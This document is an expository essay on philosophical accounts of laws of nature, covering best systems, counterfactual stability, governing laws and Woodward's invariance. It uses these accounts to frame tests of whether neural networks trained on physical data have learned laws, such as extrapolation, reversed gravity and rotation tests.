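The whole world is an odd standard for laws as well as for networks. Callender asks why the best summary of everything should also work for small parts of it. Someone summarising the whole world has only one system to describe, yet classical mechanics describes both a cannonball and a fragment of one, and relativity describes both the solar system and the Earth with its Moon. He calls this one case of the problem of "alien laws", the worry that a perfect summariser would choose laws no human scientist could use. Another case is the law "Everything is F".

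*Dynamic Humeanism* (Hicks 2017) defines laws partly by their usefulness for parts of the world. On its Epistemic Role Account, the laws are the true statements that together are best suited to yield predictions and explanations, and to be learned from repeated observations and controlled experiments. Experimenters never work on the whole universe, so the laws must hold in subsystems. Hicks calls a subsystem quasi-isolated relative to a set of laws if those laws are true when applied only to the objects inside it. The solar system comes very close to this for general relativity, but the Sun and Pluto alone do not, because other nearby objects pull strongly on Pluto.

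The best set of laws then combines four virtues:

- breadth, which is greater the more quasi-isolated subsystems the laws have;
- strength, which is greater the more the laws rule out about each such subsystem;
- modularity, which lets scientists study parts of the set separately, as they can study electric forces in the laboratory while ignoring the weak pull of gravity between charged objects;
- simplicity, which Hicks measures by the number of free constants rather than the length of the formulas.

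Breadth and strength limit each other. Hicks illustrates this with an example from the philosopher John Roberts. Suppose we add the masses of the planets and their greatest distances from the Sun to Newton's laws. The enlarged set gives far more information about the solar system, and Lewis's account seems to count everything in it as law. But the set is false of the Earth and Moon considered alone, because neither has the mass of Mars. The added facts make the set a little stronger and much less broad, so they are not laws. The gravitational constant belongs in the laws because it has the same value in every subsystem.

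Breadth also reverses the 3-bit lead that 1/r² had over M/r². If sources with other masses exist, M/r² is the broader law.

An examiner can test a network for breadth by scoring it on parts of the system it trained on, or on other systems of the same kind. For example, a network trained on the whole solar system could be tested on Jupiter and one of its moons. If its weights encode the masses of the eight planets, it resembles Newton's laws with those masses added as extra facts, and it should do badly.

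Hicks claims that breadth and strength do not depend on how anyone writes the laws. He admits that modularity and simplicity do, but they matter only after the other two have narrowed the set of candidate systems. He objects to Lewis's definition of strength because any two systems each rule out infinitely many possible worlds, so "more" has no clear meaning without a way to measure them. His own definition compares how many imaginary copies of each subsystem the laws rule out, and it needs a measure for the same reason.

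### Can equations be laws?

Physicists mostly write laws as equations, and Bielińska argues that the best system account cannot accommodate many of them. She thinks a single counterexample would refute the claim that the account fits scientific practice, though some of her examples are easier to answer than others.

She considers two ways of writing Gauss's law, which relates an electric field to the density of charge:

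∇·E = 4πρ

∂Eₓ/∂x + ∂E_y/∂y + ∂E_z/∂z = 4πρ

The shorter version needs a definition of the symbol ∇·. The longer version is therefore simpler if simplicity means fewer axioms, but the shorter one may be simpler if it means fewer symbols. Bielińska concludes that the account has no standard for comparing them. Counting bits provides one. The definition takes about 21 symbols and saves about 14 each time it is used, so it shortens the total if used at least twice. Sider's measure removes the problem because it depends only on a system's simplest set of axioms.

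Units raise a similar question. In another system of units, the right-hand side becomes ρ/ε₀, where ε₀ is a constant, and the account gives no reason to prefer either version. A defender could say that the best system uses natural units, but Bielińska replies that nobody has shown that "natural" means the same for units as for properties. A simpler reply is that the tie is harmless, because one short rule converts between the units and both versions describe the same fields. Lewis's 1973 rule for ties counts as laws only what all the tied systems share. Wheeler points out that systems in different languages share no axioms, so a defender would have to compare what the equations mean rather than how they look.

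Idealisations are harder to accommodate. The ideal gas law,

pV = nRT

relates the pressure, volume, amount and temperature of a gas whose particles have no size and do not attract or repel one another. No such gas exists, so the law describes no part of the mosaic. The philosopher Toby Friend replies that an idealised law is a simplification of a more accurate "super-law", which does belong to the best system. For gases this could be van der Waals's equation, which turns into the ideal gas law when the constants for the particles' size and attraction are zero. Bielińska answers that scientists treat both equations as laws, and that some idealised laws have no known super-law. Her example is Planck's law for the radiation of a perfectly absorbing body.

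She also argues that even an exact law has no exact instances, because no system is perfectly isolated. This is true of laws about a single influence. Two bodies rarely move exactly as the inverse-square law alone predicts, because other things pull on them too. Her example, however, is a pushed body whose acceleration does not match F = ma because it also meets air resistance. This does not support her point, because F is the total force, including resistance.

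One reply is to allow lossy laws, which fit the facts only approximately. Bielińska asks how much error to tolerate. If a force of one newton gives a one-kilogram body an acceleration of 1.2 metres per second squared instead of 1, does the case still support the law? What about 1.02? The two-part code avoids a cut-off only by sending corrections along with the law, and Lewis would not have accepted the law without those corrections.

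Bielińska thinks that patching the account for every objection might make it incoherent. She also notes that much of the trouble comes from requiring laws to be theorems of the deductive system that best balances simplicity and strength. A Humean could drop that requirement and still hold that laws depend only on what happens, though she does not know what the resulting account would look like. Hicks's account goes part of the way, because it gives laws credit for subsystems they describe only approximately. But it still requires the laws themselves to be true, so it excludes the ideal gas law, as Lewis's does.

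## Must a law say what would happen in cases that never occur?

Scientists often use laws to answer questions about things that never happen. An engineer can work out what a bridge would do in a storm worse than any that will ever hit it, and an astronomer can say where a space probe would be now if it had left a week later. Lewis judges laws by how well they summarise what does happen, which makes their usefulness in imaginary cases look like a side benefit. Other philosophers think this usefulness is what makes them laws.

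### The penny and the pocket

In 1947 Nelson Goodman pointed out a difference between laws and accidental generalisations. All the coins in his pocket on VE Day were silver, but nobody would conclude that a copper penny that was elsewhere that day would have been silver if it had been in his pocket. In contrast, because all copper conducts heat, we can conclude that a certain door handle would have conducted heat if it had been copper. Philosophers say that laws, unlike accidental generalisations, support counterfactuals.

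Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, shows that every accidental regularity would still have held under some counterfactual suppositions, so passing some of these tests does not make a regularity a law. Suppose that all fifty pears on a tree happen to be ripe. That is not a law, but if there had been another pear on the tree, it would have been ripe too, because it would have had the same weather. The pears would also have been ripe if Lange had worn a different shirt.

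Lange gives a counterexample to the idea that a law survives every supposition that an accident survives, and others besides. Suppose all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an electrical insulator, the wires would have been useless, but they would still have been copper. The accident therefore survives this supposition, while the law that copper conducts electricity does not.

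### Which comes first, the law or the counterfactual?

The obvious repair is to ignore suppositions that contradict the laws, so that a law is a truth that would still have held under any supposition consistent with them. Lange thinks this definition is nearly right, but in *Laws and Their Stability* he says its main problem is that it uses the laws to pick out which suppositions count. Anyone using it to find the laws would already have to know them.

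The usual theories of counterfactuals add to this circularity because they rely on laws to determine which counterfactuals are true. On Goodman's theory, "if that match had been struck, it would have lit" is true because the lighting follows from the striking, conditions such as dry wood and enough oxygen, and a law connecting them to the lighting. On Lewis's theory, a counterfactual is true if, in the possible worlds most like ours where its first half is true, its second half is also true. When judging likeness, Lewis gives the most weight to avoiding large and widespread violations of our laws.

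This is not a problem for Lewis, who identifies laws by the best system before turning to counterfactuals, but it is a problem for anyone who hopes to define laws by the counterfactuals they support. In *A Modest Proposal*, Maudlin distinguishes two meanings of "support". One is about how people reason, in that anyone who accepts something as a law will also accept certain counterfactuals. The other is that the law makes those counterfactuals true. The first claim can be correct whether laws or counterfactuals are more fundamental, and testing a network requires only that claim.

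### Stable sets

Lange's way out is to stop asking about one truth at a time. Take a set of truths about what happens, none of which says that anything is a law, and include everything that follows from them logically. The set is stable if it meets this condition:

for every supposition p consistent with the set, and every member m of the set, m would still have been true if p had been true.

The word "law" does not appear in the condition. Each set determines for itself which suppositions count. The coins show how this works.

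| Set of truths | A supposition consistent with the set | Would every member still have been true? |
|---|---|---|
| The laws | This penny had been in the pocket | Yes |
| The laws, and "every coin in the pocket was silver" | This penny had been in the pocket | No, because the penny is copper |
| The same, and "this penny is copper" | A second penny had been in the pocket | No, because the second penny is copper too |
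| Every truth | Only suppositions that are already true | Yes, trivially |

In the second row, the set doesn't specify what the penny is made of, so the supposition is consistent with the set and counts against it. Adding "this penny is copper" rules out that supposition, but others remain, and ruling out each one requires adding another truth.

Suppose the set contains the sentence about the pocket but omits the fact that it stayed dry on Goodman's street that day. Take the possibility that either a copper coin was in the pocket or it rained. The set allows rain, so it allows this too. For the set to be stable, it must be true that if one of the two had happened, it would have been the rain, and there is no reason to believe that. The set therefore has to include the weather, and by the same reasoning every other truth. The problem does not arise if the set contains "copper conducts heat"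 instead of the sentence about the pocket, because if either copper had failed to conduct heat or it had rained, it would surely have rained. Lange concludes that the laws form the only set that is stable for a non-trivial reason.

The laws are stable as a group, but the law that copper conducts heat would not be stable by itself. If electrons had been lighter, copper might not have conducted heat. The supposition that electrons are lighter contradicts other laws but is consistent with the law about copper.

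According to the review of his 2009 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Lange also requires the laws to survive suppositions made inside other suppositions. For example, if we had had 23rd-century technology, then if we had tried to push a body past the speed of light, we would still have failed. This requirement creates a difficulty for Lewis. Lange points out that the best system for a universe containing only one electron would presumably include "every particle is an electron" and would not mention copper. On Lewis's account, then, the laws would have been different if there had been only one electron, and they could not have determined what a second particle would have done.

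It is less clear whether Lange has escaped the circle. His definition does not mention laws, but people may be sure that copper would still have conducted heat only because they already think it is a law that copper conducts heat. According to Hildebrand's *Non-Humean theories of natural necessity*, Lange's later work takes particular facts about what would have happened as basic and lets the laws depend on them. This removes the circle, but it leaves a great many such facts with nothing further to explain them.

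### Laws that govern

Philosophers who think that laws govern events have another explanation. In the 1970s, Dretske and Michael Tooley separately developed the same kind of theory as Armstrong, in which a law is a relation between properties. Dretske compared it to the relations a constitution sets up between offices. If a president needs the consent of Congress to do something, then whoever holds the office needs it, and a candidate who lost the election would have needed it too if they had won. Likewise, a relation between being copper and conducting heat would stay the same if there were one more copper object.

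Van Fraassen asked what this relation is and why it should guarantee that every F is a G. These questions are now known as the identification problem and the inference problem. One reply to the inference problem treats the guarantee as an axiom. The relation is defined as the one such that, necessarily, if it holds between F and G, then all Fs are Gs. Hildebrand defends this reply on the grounds that every theory has to specify how its basic notions behave, though critics can still call the notion unintelligible or extravagant. Armstrong and Tooley also face a consistency problem, because they hold that the relation has necessity built into its nature but that fundamental properties do not.

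The axiom is not quite enough for counterfactuals, because it covers only things that are actually F. To conclude that this handle would have conducted heat if it had been copper, one also has to assume that the relation would still have held in that case. The assumption is plausible, but it is a form of the stability that Lange starts from.

Maudlin treats it as a fundamental fact that certain laws hold. To evaluate a counterfactual, he takes the state of the world at a moment, changes the part that the supposition concerns, and lets the laws produce what follows, much as a physicist does in a computer simulation. Hildebrand objects that this view puts no limit on what could be a law, even one that prescribes a jumble of events, so it gives no reason to expect laws to produce regularities.

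Maudlin argues mainly from the practice of physics. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he notes that an empty, flat space-time satisfies the equations of general relativity. It would also satisfy a rival theory in which special relativity is the whole truth about space-time and gravity works in some other way. If either theory could govern such a world, the same complete history is compatible with different laws, so the history does not determine which laws hold.

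### The fifty-fifth pairing

Dewar and Weatherall's world of rock, paper and scissor resembles a larger one that Tooley described earlier, in 1977. Tooley's world contains ten types of fundamental particle, so there are 55 kinds of meeting between two particles, 10 between particles of the same type and 45 between particles of different types. Scientists have carefully studied 54 of these and found 54 unrelated laws, one for each. The remaining pair, X and Y, never meet, because the particles are so placed, and the world is deterministic enough, that no X can ever come near a Y.

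Tooley thinks it reasonable to believe that there is a law about X and Y even though they never meet. The law might be that an event of type P would occur if they met, or that an event of type Q would. Everything that ever happens would be the same under either law, so the facts about what happens cannot make one of them the law.

A Humean replies that Tooley has described one possibility twice. Since X never meets Y, "whenever X meets Y, P occurs" and "whenever X meets Y, Q occurs" are both true, and there is no reason to include either in the best system. There is then no fact about what X would do to Y. According to the Stanford entry, John Roberts offers a softer reply, that whether a generalisation counts as a law depends on the theory under discussion. Each of Tooley's descriptions can then be correct in its own context without there being two worlds. The entry's objection is that Roberts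 designed this dependence for the phrase "law of nature" alone, when it ought to resemble the way context affects other words.

The words "none of which has anything to do with the others" are essential to the case. Suppose instead that each type has a strength q, and that the force between two types is proportional to the product of their strengths. Then, for any third type Z,

force(X, Y) = force(X, Z) × force(Y, Z) / force(Z, Z)

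and the 54 studied meetings settle the last one, just as a single law could for rock and scissor. The Humean and Tooley would then give the same answer. They differ only if nothing connects the missing case with the ones that occur.

A network trained on Tooley's 54 pairings would still produce an output for X and Y, because a network produces an output for any numerical input. On Tooley's view that output is right or wrong even though nobody in that world could check it, whereas on the Humean view it is neither.

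### Why would a summary cover what never happens?

Humeans have to explain why physicists want laws that cover imaginary cases. *Making best systems best for us*, by Jaag and Loew, takes up this challenge, which comes from the philosopher Ned Hall. Newton's laws are preferable to Kepler's partly because they also determine how the planets would have moved if they had started differently. Coulomb's law gives the force between any two charges at any distance, including combinations that exist nowhere. Jaag and Loew call this feature modal latitude, meaning that the laws permit a wide range of starting conditions. It looks like a defect to someone who only wants a summary of what happens, because a law that permits more gives less information about the actual world.

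Hall's "phony" constant is an extreme version of the sentence about the planets lining up. It encodes the position, mass and charge of every particle at one moment in a single number, made by interleaving all their digits. Deterministic laws together with that number imply the entire history of the universe. By the standard of efficient summary, the number should be an excellent addition to the laws, but no physicist would consider it a law, and if it were one, only one history would be physically possible.

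Jaag and Loew answer, much as Dorst does, that laws have to be useful to creatures with limited knowledge, who never know the exact state of anything. When physicists model colliding beams of protons, they leave out many outside influences and describe other parts of the machine only roughly, so the situation in their model never occurs. A law that applied only to the exact states of actual things would be useless to them, because they could never know the right numbers to put into it. A law that covers imaginary cases lets them predict real ones, provided that small errors in the input cause only small errors in the answer. The phony constant fails this condition badly. Its first thousand digits might give the first digit of the mass of each of a thousand particles, which predicts nothing. A rough value of the gravitational constant, by contrast, gives roughly the right force between any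 two masses.

The answer makes lawhood depend partly on us, though Jaag and Loew stress that any embodied creature would share the limits in question. Measurement error explains why a law should cover values close to the actual ones, but for remote values Jaag and Loew have to rely more on simplicity, since a law that stops applying at some value needs an extra clause. Neither reason helps with X and Y. A law about them would be useful to scientists who didn't know that the two never meet, but on a Humean view nothing would make one candidate law true rather than the other.

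### Four units apart

Lange's condition and Jaag and Loew's account lead to the same test for a network. The examiner chooses states that the law allows and the training data omit, and compares the network's predictions with what the law implies for them. These states can be ones that occur in the world, because the network has no more training examples of a distance missing from its data than of one that no pair of bodies ever reaches.

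Some networks cannot be tested on cases that never occur, because their inputs cannot describe those cases. For example, a network might learn from one planet's orbit to return that planet's position at a given time. The planet's starting point is built into the weights, like Hall's constant, so there is no input for a planet that started elsewhere. A network that receives a position and velocity and returns the next ones can be tested with a different starting point.

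In the force example, the law gives a force of 1/16, or 0.0625, at r = 4, twice the largest distance in the data.

| Model | Predicted force at r = 4 |
|---|---|
| A, the table | none |
| B, the cubic | about −6.6 |
| C, 1/r² | 0.0625 |
| D, M/r² with M = 1 | 0.0625 |

The minus sign means that the cubic predicts a repulsion, about a hundred times as strong as the true attraction. Measurement error in the training data typically moves the figure by about 0.26 either way, too little to change the verdict. The cubic starts to fail close to the data, with an error above 0.05 from about r = 2.2 and a predicted repulsion beyond about r = 2.4. If the examiner extends the table to use its nearest entry, the table gives about 0.25, which is four times too strong but still much better than the cubic's prediction.

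The degree-five polynomial, which a test on new readings usually could not distinguish from 1/r², does even worse. Without noise it gives about −28 at r = 4, and the noise typically shifts that by about 25 in either direction. Its extra flexibility let it fit the curve more closely between r = 1 and r = 2 but left it less constrained outside that range.

The test can also decide between 1/r² and the formula written with the bent distance s, which counting symbols could not do. At r = 4 the bent formula gives 1/36, or about 0.028, whatever language it is written in, while 1/r² gives 1/16, or about 0.063. The examiner needs a sensible tolerance, because the true force is less than 0.05 beyond about r = 4.5, and with the old tolerance a model that always predicted zero force would pass there.

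### A world with its law written down

The answer 0.0625 is right because the example stipulates the law. To check such an answer in nature, someone would have to place two bodies 4 units apart and measure, and the case would then have occurred. If a supposed law of nature is false outside the range where anyone has checked it, an examiner who extrapolates from it will mark the network against a wrong answer.

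A simulator removes this difficulty. Its law is a few lines of code that turn one state into the next, so the examiner can start it from any state and see what would happen in that simulated world. This follows Maudlin's recipe for counterfactuals. Kang and colleagues could say how a ball faster than any in their training videos should have moved because they had the simulator's code.

A simulator of Tooley's world would have 55 routines, one of which never runs. There would be a fact about what X would do to Y, and anyone could learn it by reading the code. That does not show that our world has such facts. A Humean can say that the program is one more particular thing, stored on a disk, and that the simulated world is only part of the mosaic.

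The code also differs slightly from the equation it came from, because a simulator moves in small steps and its errors accumulate. Wang, Priye and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Counterfactually Robust Physical World Models*, checked for this before training any networks. They built simulators of charged particles exchanging energy with waves in a ring, particles and electromagnetic fields on a grid, and shallow water, and ran each for 50,000 steps to see whether it conserved the quantities it should. The energy drifted by about one part in 100,000 or less. The checks also revealed two faults in how the programs advanced time and a spurious force that particles exerted on themselves, all of which would later have looked like failures of the networks.

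### Reversed gravity

Some researchers go beyond testing predictions in states that the law allows. They change the law itself and test whether a network trained under the old law can follow the new one. Lange's condition doesn't require this. The supposition that gravity repels contradicts the laws, so they don't have to remain true under it. Lange does think that such suppositions can have true consequences, as in the example of the useless copper wires. But if a network kept predicting attraction, that would not show that it had failed to learn the law of attraction.

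The line between the two demands depends partly on how one writes the law. If the law is that masses attract with a fixed strength, reversed gravity is a different law. If the law is that the force is G times some function, for every number G, then a negative G is just another case. The second reading is the natural one for electric charges, because they come in two signs. Lange also allows grades of necessity, with a smaller stable set inside the laws. Newton's second law might belong to such a set, if bodies would have obeyed it whatever the forces between them. Someone who reverses gravity and keeps the second law is asking about that smaller set.

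Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models*, tested whether learned simulators meet the stronger demand. Each network received the positions, momenta and masses of three bodies moving in a plane under gravity, along with the gravitational strength G, and learned to predict the next step. G was always positive in training. The researchers then set G to −0.5, −1 and −1.5, so that the bodies repelled one another, and ran the networks for 2,000 steps, a hundred times the length of the training runs. They compared each run with two true ones from the same starting state, one under attraction and one under repulsion, and recorded which was closer.

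The networks differed in two design features. Some conserved energy approximately, because they learned a formula for the energy and used a method of stepping forward in time that nearly preserves it. Some had a "factored" force: the network learned how the force depends on the positions, and the program then multiplied the result by G. Networks without a factored force received G as an input and could use it in any way.

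| Network | Nearly conserves a learned energy | Force multiplied by G | Energy error after 2,000 steps, as a multiple of the starting energy | Closer to repulsion when G is negative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | no | no | over 10,000 | no |
| Energy-conserving | yes | no | 3.9 | no |
| Factored | no | yes | over 10,000 | yes, with error 0.35 |
| Both | yes | yes | 1.7 | yes, with error 0.08 |

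The errors in the last column are squared distances from the true repulsive path, divided by that path's variance, so a network that always guessed the average would score about 1. In another comparison, the energy-conserving network without the factored force scored about 2.7 at every negative value of G. Multiplying by G allowed a network to follow reversed gravity, and conserving energy kept long runs from blowing up. The long runs were still not accurate, since even the best network's energy was wrong by 170% at the end.

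Wang and colleagues tested other explanations for the difference. Larger networks did not help. With more training data, the error of the energy-conserving network without the factored force rose from 0.76 (32 training runs) to 2.67 (512 runs), as the additional examples of attraction reinforced a pattern that was wrong once the sign changed. A network trained on both signs of G did reproduce repulsion, which was no longer a new case for it, but its long runs still diverged. When the researchers gave the factored network a second, unrestricted route from inputs to force, that route supplied about 42% of the force, and the error under reversed gravity rose to 0.43. Penalising the second route brought the error back to 0.09.

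The way a network receives G also mattered. In a simpler test with coupled oscillators, a model that multiplied by the coupling had an error of 0.0035 at a coupling value it was not trained on. A flexible network that received the coupling as a plain number had an error of about 0.07. One that received it through features centred on positive values had an error close to 1, although it had the most parameters. All the models fitted the training range about equally well, so these are differences in inductive bias.

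The success of the factored networks is less impressive than it first appears, as the researchers partly acknowledge. The designers wrote the force as G times a learned term, so changing the sign of G reverses the force whatever the network has learned. The network had to learn only the shape of the force, but that shape had to be accurate along paths that repelled bodies follow and attracted ones may not. This is a test of the weaker kind, on states the data may have omitted, and the error of 0.08 suggests that the network did fairly well on it.

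Two further results fit this reading. A factored network trained on three bodies still followed repulsion with 32 bodies, which shows that what it had learned about pairs carried over to larger systems. With electric charges, where an unseen combination of signs is an ordinary case of the same law, the factored network's error was 0.52, against 1.42 for an unrestricted one. The factored network was only slightly better than guessing the average.

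Data from within a range cannot settle what happens outside it, so Wang and colleagues propose a rule in their companion paper on the three simulators. A network can answer a question about an unseen value of a quantity if its designers have specified how that quantity enters the law and the network has learned the rest correctly. The rule predicts failure for quantities the designers had not provided for, such as the exponent in a power law, and the networks' errors in those cases were 7 to a billion times larger than on familiar values. Networks given the missing information succeeded. The rule also applies to the force at r = 4, where the formula 1/r² does well because someone wrote down how distance enters.

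Designers can build a wrong assumption into a network, and the training data may not reveal it. Wang and colleagues simulated a world in which the force depends on G², so changing the sign of G has no effect. A network built to multiply by G fitted the positive values almost as well as one built to multiply by G², with errors of 0.014 and 0.010 respectively. At negative values, the first network predicted a repulsion that did not exist, and its error was 0.343, against 0.022 for the second. In a related test, two of the candidates, one that multiplied by G and one that ignored its sign, fitted the positive data equally well. Extra data at positive values of G narrowed the candidates to one form only half the time, whereas a single query at G = −1 did so every time.

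## Must a law still hold when conditions are changed?

The query at G = −1 settled the form of the force because it changed a quantity that was always positive in the training data. James Woodward builds his account on such changes. He thinks a relation can explain things if it would still hold when someone changes the quantities it relates, and he cares much less about whether it counts as a law.

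### The barometer and the storm

In one of Woodward's examples, falling air pressure causes storms and also makes a barometer's needle drop. Someone watching the needle can therefore predict storms, but pushing it down does not cause one. If someone repeatedly fixed the needle at randomly chosen readings, those readings would no longer be correlated with storms.

Nailing the needle is an intervention. Woodward sets four conditions for an intervention that tests whether changing X changes Y:

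1. It changes X, and nothing else is responsible for that change.
2. It moves X to a value for which the relation under test predicts a different Y.
3. It affects Y only through X.
4. It is not correlated with other causes of Y, apart from those on the path through X.

Lowering the air pressure would move the needle and bring a storm, but it breaks the third condition because pressure acts on the weather directly rather than through the needle. A drug trial breaks the same condition if the patients know they are getting the drug and their hopes help them recover.

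These conditions use the word "cause", so they cannot explain causation to someone who lacks the idea. Woodward accepts this but denies that his account is circular. To find out whether the needle affects the weather, an experimenter must know what moved the needle, but need not already know whether the needle affects the weather. A follower of Lewis would not be satisfied, because Lewis wanted to build laws out of particular facts alone.

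Woodward calls a relation invariant if it holds under at least some interventions on its own variables. The range of changes under which it holds is its domain of invariance. He requires interventions on the relation's own variables because every pattern holds under some changes, even that of the fifty ripe pears. The pattern of silver coins in Goodman's pocket fails this stricter requirement, since putting a penny there would not have turned it to silver.

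Woodward's notion of invariance is awkward as an account of laws because it excludes the law that nothing can accelerate past the speed of light. No physically possible change would disrupt that law, but it is not invariant in his sense because it does not relate changes in one quantity to changes in another. Woodward concludes that some laws explain nothing.

### A car's throttle

The idea is older than Woodward's account. In 1944 the economist Trygve Haavelmo described a driver who tests a car on a flat, dry road and finds an accurate relation between throttle position and top speed. A hill, a headwind or a worn part would change that relation, but the laws of thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo said that the throttle relation has little autonomy compared with these general laws.

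He also proposed a measure. Let S be the class of all the structures that might describe the economy in some conceivable situation, and W the part of S in which a relation A holds. The relation's autonomy is greater the larger W is compared with S, so a natural way to write it is

autonomy(A) = size(W) / size(S)

Haavelmo did not explain how to measure the size of a relation's domain, the range of changes under which it holds. Woodward avoids the problem where he can by comparing domains directly. Any change that breaks the general engineering principles also breaks the throttle relation, but many changes break only the throttle relation. The throttle relation's domain therefore lies wholly inside that of the principles and is smaller by any sensible measure. The ideal gas law's domain likewise lies inside that of van der Waals's equation.

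The throttle relation still explains the car's speed within its domain, though not very deeply. Hitchcock and Woodward make the same point about a plant whose height depends on water and fertiliser:

height = a₁ × water + a₂ × fertiliser + error

Nobody would call this a law. If it correctly gives the extra height from extra water, though, it shows what the height depends on.

Invariance also differs from scope, the number of systems a relation covers. A formula for the pull of one kind of spring could hold through many changes in the spring's length even if only one such spring existed. In *From Observation to Insight*, Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026) give scope more weight. They argue that machine learning should look for reusable mechanisms, and treat laws as mechanisms of exceptionally broad scope. Woodward's distinction seems useful here because a network may have learned a relation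 that holds through every change to one system but applies to no other.

The philosopher Brian Skyrms put a number on a related idea in the 1970s. He called a probability resilient if learning further facts would hardly alter it. For a statement q and a list of further facts p₁, p₂ and so on,

resilience = 1 − max |P(q) − P(q | pⱼ)|

where the maximum runs over the facts on the list and their combinations. In the force example, let q be "the next reading will be within 0.05 of 1/r²". If the list contains only facts about distance, the probability stays near 1 and so does the resilience. If the list includes "the source has mass 2", the probability falls to almost nothing, and the resilience with it.

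Woodward's test requires someone to change the facts, while Skyrms's measure depends only on learning them. Suppose a storm follows every drop of a barometer needle. No ordinary fact about the weather would then lower the probability of a storm after a drop, so the relation is perfectly resilient and breaks only when someone nails the needle in place.

### Places, interventions and symmetries

People use "invariance" for at least three different properties. A relation may still hold under interventions. It may be the same in samples from different places or populations, where nobody has deliberately changed anything. Or it may have a symmetry, meaning it keeps its form when the whole system is rotated or moved, or described from another frame of reference.

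Economists found the Phillips curve, an inverse relation between inflation and unemployment, in the records of many Western countries from the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century. Robert Lucas argued that it would not survive a government's attempt to use it. He reasoned that higher inflation reduces unemployment only while employers or workers mistake a general rise in prices for a rise in their own prices or wages, and that they stop making this mistake once they expect inflation. If he was right, a relation can hold across many countries and decades and still fail under the intervention that matters to policy.

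Symmetry is distinct from both truth and invariance under changed conditions. Near the ground, an object's weight is its mass times 9.8 m/s², directed downwards. That rule holds for any mass, but it singles out one direction in space. A law of gravity in which the force fell off as 1/r³ would treat all directions alike, but it would be false. In his 1963 Nobel lecture, the physicist Eugene Wigner placed symmetries on a separate level from laws, saying that they give structure to the laws as the laws give structure to events. For Woodward, symmetries are invariance requirements that physicists rank above others because they have found fundamental laws that meet them.

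Nancy Cartwright complains that writers on this subject, especially Woodward, sometimes use "invariance" so broadly that it is no longer a natural word for what they mean. Distinguishing the three properties answers part of her complaint, and each property also needs its own procedure.

### Fitting the relation in several environments

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned invariance across environments into a statistical test. They start with a quantity Y, some possible causes of it, and data from several environments, such as an undisturbed experiment and a disturbed one. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, and nobody has interfered with Y itself, then the way Y depends on S should be the same in every environment. For each set S, the hypothesis under test is that one set of coefficients γ, zero for every variable outside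 S, satisfies

Yᵉ = Xᵉγ + εᵉ in every environment e

where the errors εᵉ have the same distribution throughout and are independent of the variables in S. The procedure rejects the sets that fail and keeps only the variables that all the surviving sets share. If each test has a 5% chance of rejecting a true hypothesis, the set of true causes survives at least 95% of the time. When it does, every variable on the final list is a member of it.

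For example, in experiments that switched off genes in yeast, the activity of one gene varied more in the disturbed cells than in the undisturbed ones. Once the researchers took account of a second gene's activity, the difference was no longer significant. The second gene is therefore a plausible cause, but not a proven one, because failing to find a difference does not prove that there is none, and other sets of genes may pass the same test. If the environments are all alike, even the empty set can pass, and the method identifies no causes.

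In the force example, suppose the experimenter repeats the 1,000 readings with a source of mass 2 and fits F = c/r² to each batch. The fits give c = 1 for the first batch and c = 2 for the second, with an uncertainty of about 0.0006, so the relation between force and distance alone is not invariant. Fitting F = kM/r² gives k = 1 in both. But if the method allows any form of relation, it will identify only the mass as a cause. The distances had the same spread in both batches, so a relation between force and mass alone is also invariant.

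The cubic can also fail the test without any data from outside the original range. If we split the readings at a distance of 1.5 and fit a cubic to each half, the coefficient of r³ is about −1.40 in the near half and −0.25 in the far half. Each is uncertain by about 0.19, so they differ by more than four standard errors. The constant in c/r² is 1 in both halves. A polynomial of degree five would go undetected, because noise over such short ranges makes its coefficients too uncertain to compare. Researchers ran a test of this kind when they used a transformer trained on planetary orbits to fit a force law separately to five samples of galaxies.

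### Doubling the mass

The most direct test of invariance is to set one variable from outside and compare the network's prediction with what happens. If the experimenter replaces the source with one twice as heavy, the force at r = 2 is 2/4 = 0.5. The replacement must not carry an electric charge or sit closer to the second body, because either would break the third condition.

| Model | Prediction at r = 2 with the mass doubled | Distances at which it is right to within 0.05, mass 1 |
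|---|---|---|
| A, the table (nearest entry) | about 0.25 | about 1 to 2.2 |
| B, the cubic | about 0.25 | about 0.9 to 2.2 |
| C, 1/r² | 0.25 | all |
| D, M/r² | 0.5 | all |

Only Model D is right. The others are off by 25 times the measurement error, so a single reading is enough to reject them. Model C had come out ahead by 3 bits on the bit count.

On Woodward's account, the three failures are not equally serious. Mass does not appear in 1/r², so doubling the mass changes that formula's background conditions, and the formula still holds under every intervention on distance. The cubic also holds under some interventions on distance, so it is invariant, and even explanatory, within a narrow domain, much as the throttle relation is. With the mass held at 1, the cubic's domain lies inside that of 1/r², which lies inside that of M/r².

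A network with an input for the mass does not automatically do better. If the mass is 1 in every training example, a unit computes something like tanh(ar + dM + b), and only the sum d + b affects its output. Plain gradient descent changes d and b by equal amounts, so d − b keeps its random initial value. At M = 2 the output also depends on d − b. Two networks that agree perfectly on the training data can therefore respond differently to a doubled mass just because their starting weights differed.

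Biologists can carry out this test by disturbing genes. Posner and colleagues cite evidence that large networks trained on gene activity in single cells do not yet outperform simpler methods at predicting the effects. They also cite an analysis in which these networks' connections between genes reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which control which, much as a barometer's reading is correlated with a storm but does not cause it.

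### Rotating the input

To test a symmetry, an examiner transforms the input, runs the network, and checks whether the output has transformed in the matching way. Researchers call a function with this property equivariant. For a network f and a rotation g, *Implicit Augmentation from Distributional Symmetry in Turbulence Super-Resolution* (2025) defines the equivariance error as

‖f(g·x) − g·f(x)‖

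and averages it over many rotations and inputs.

The models in the force example pass the rotation test automatically because their only spatial input is distance, which rotation does not change. Suppose a network takes a position in a plane, with the source at the centre, and returns a force with two components. At (2, 0) it correctly gives (−0.25, 0). A quarter turn moves the body to (0, 2), where the force should be (0, −0.25). If the network gives (0.02, −0.24), its error is √(0.02² + 0.01²), or about 0.022.

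The calculation uses no measured forces. As *Turbulence teaches equivariance to neural networks* (2026) explains, an examiner can therefore run the test on any model, but the result does not by itself measure accuracy. For example, a network that always returned zero would have no equivariance error.

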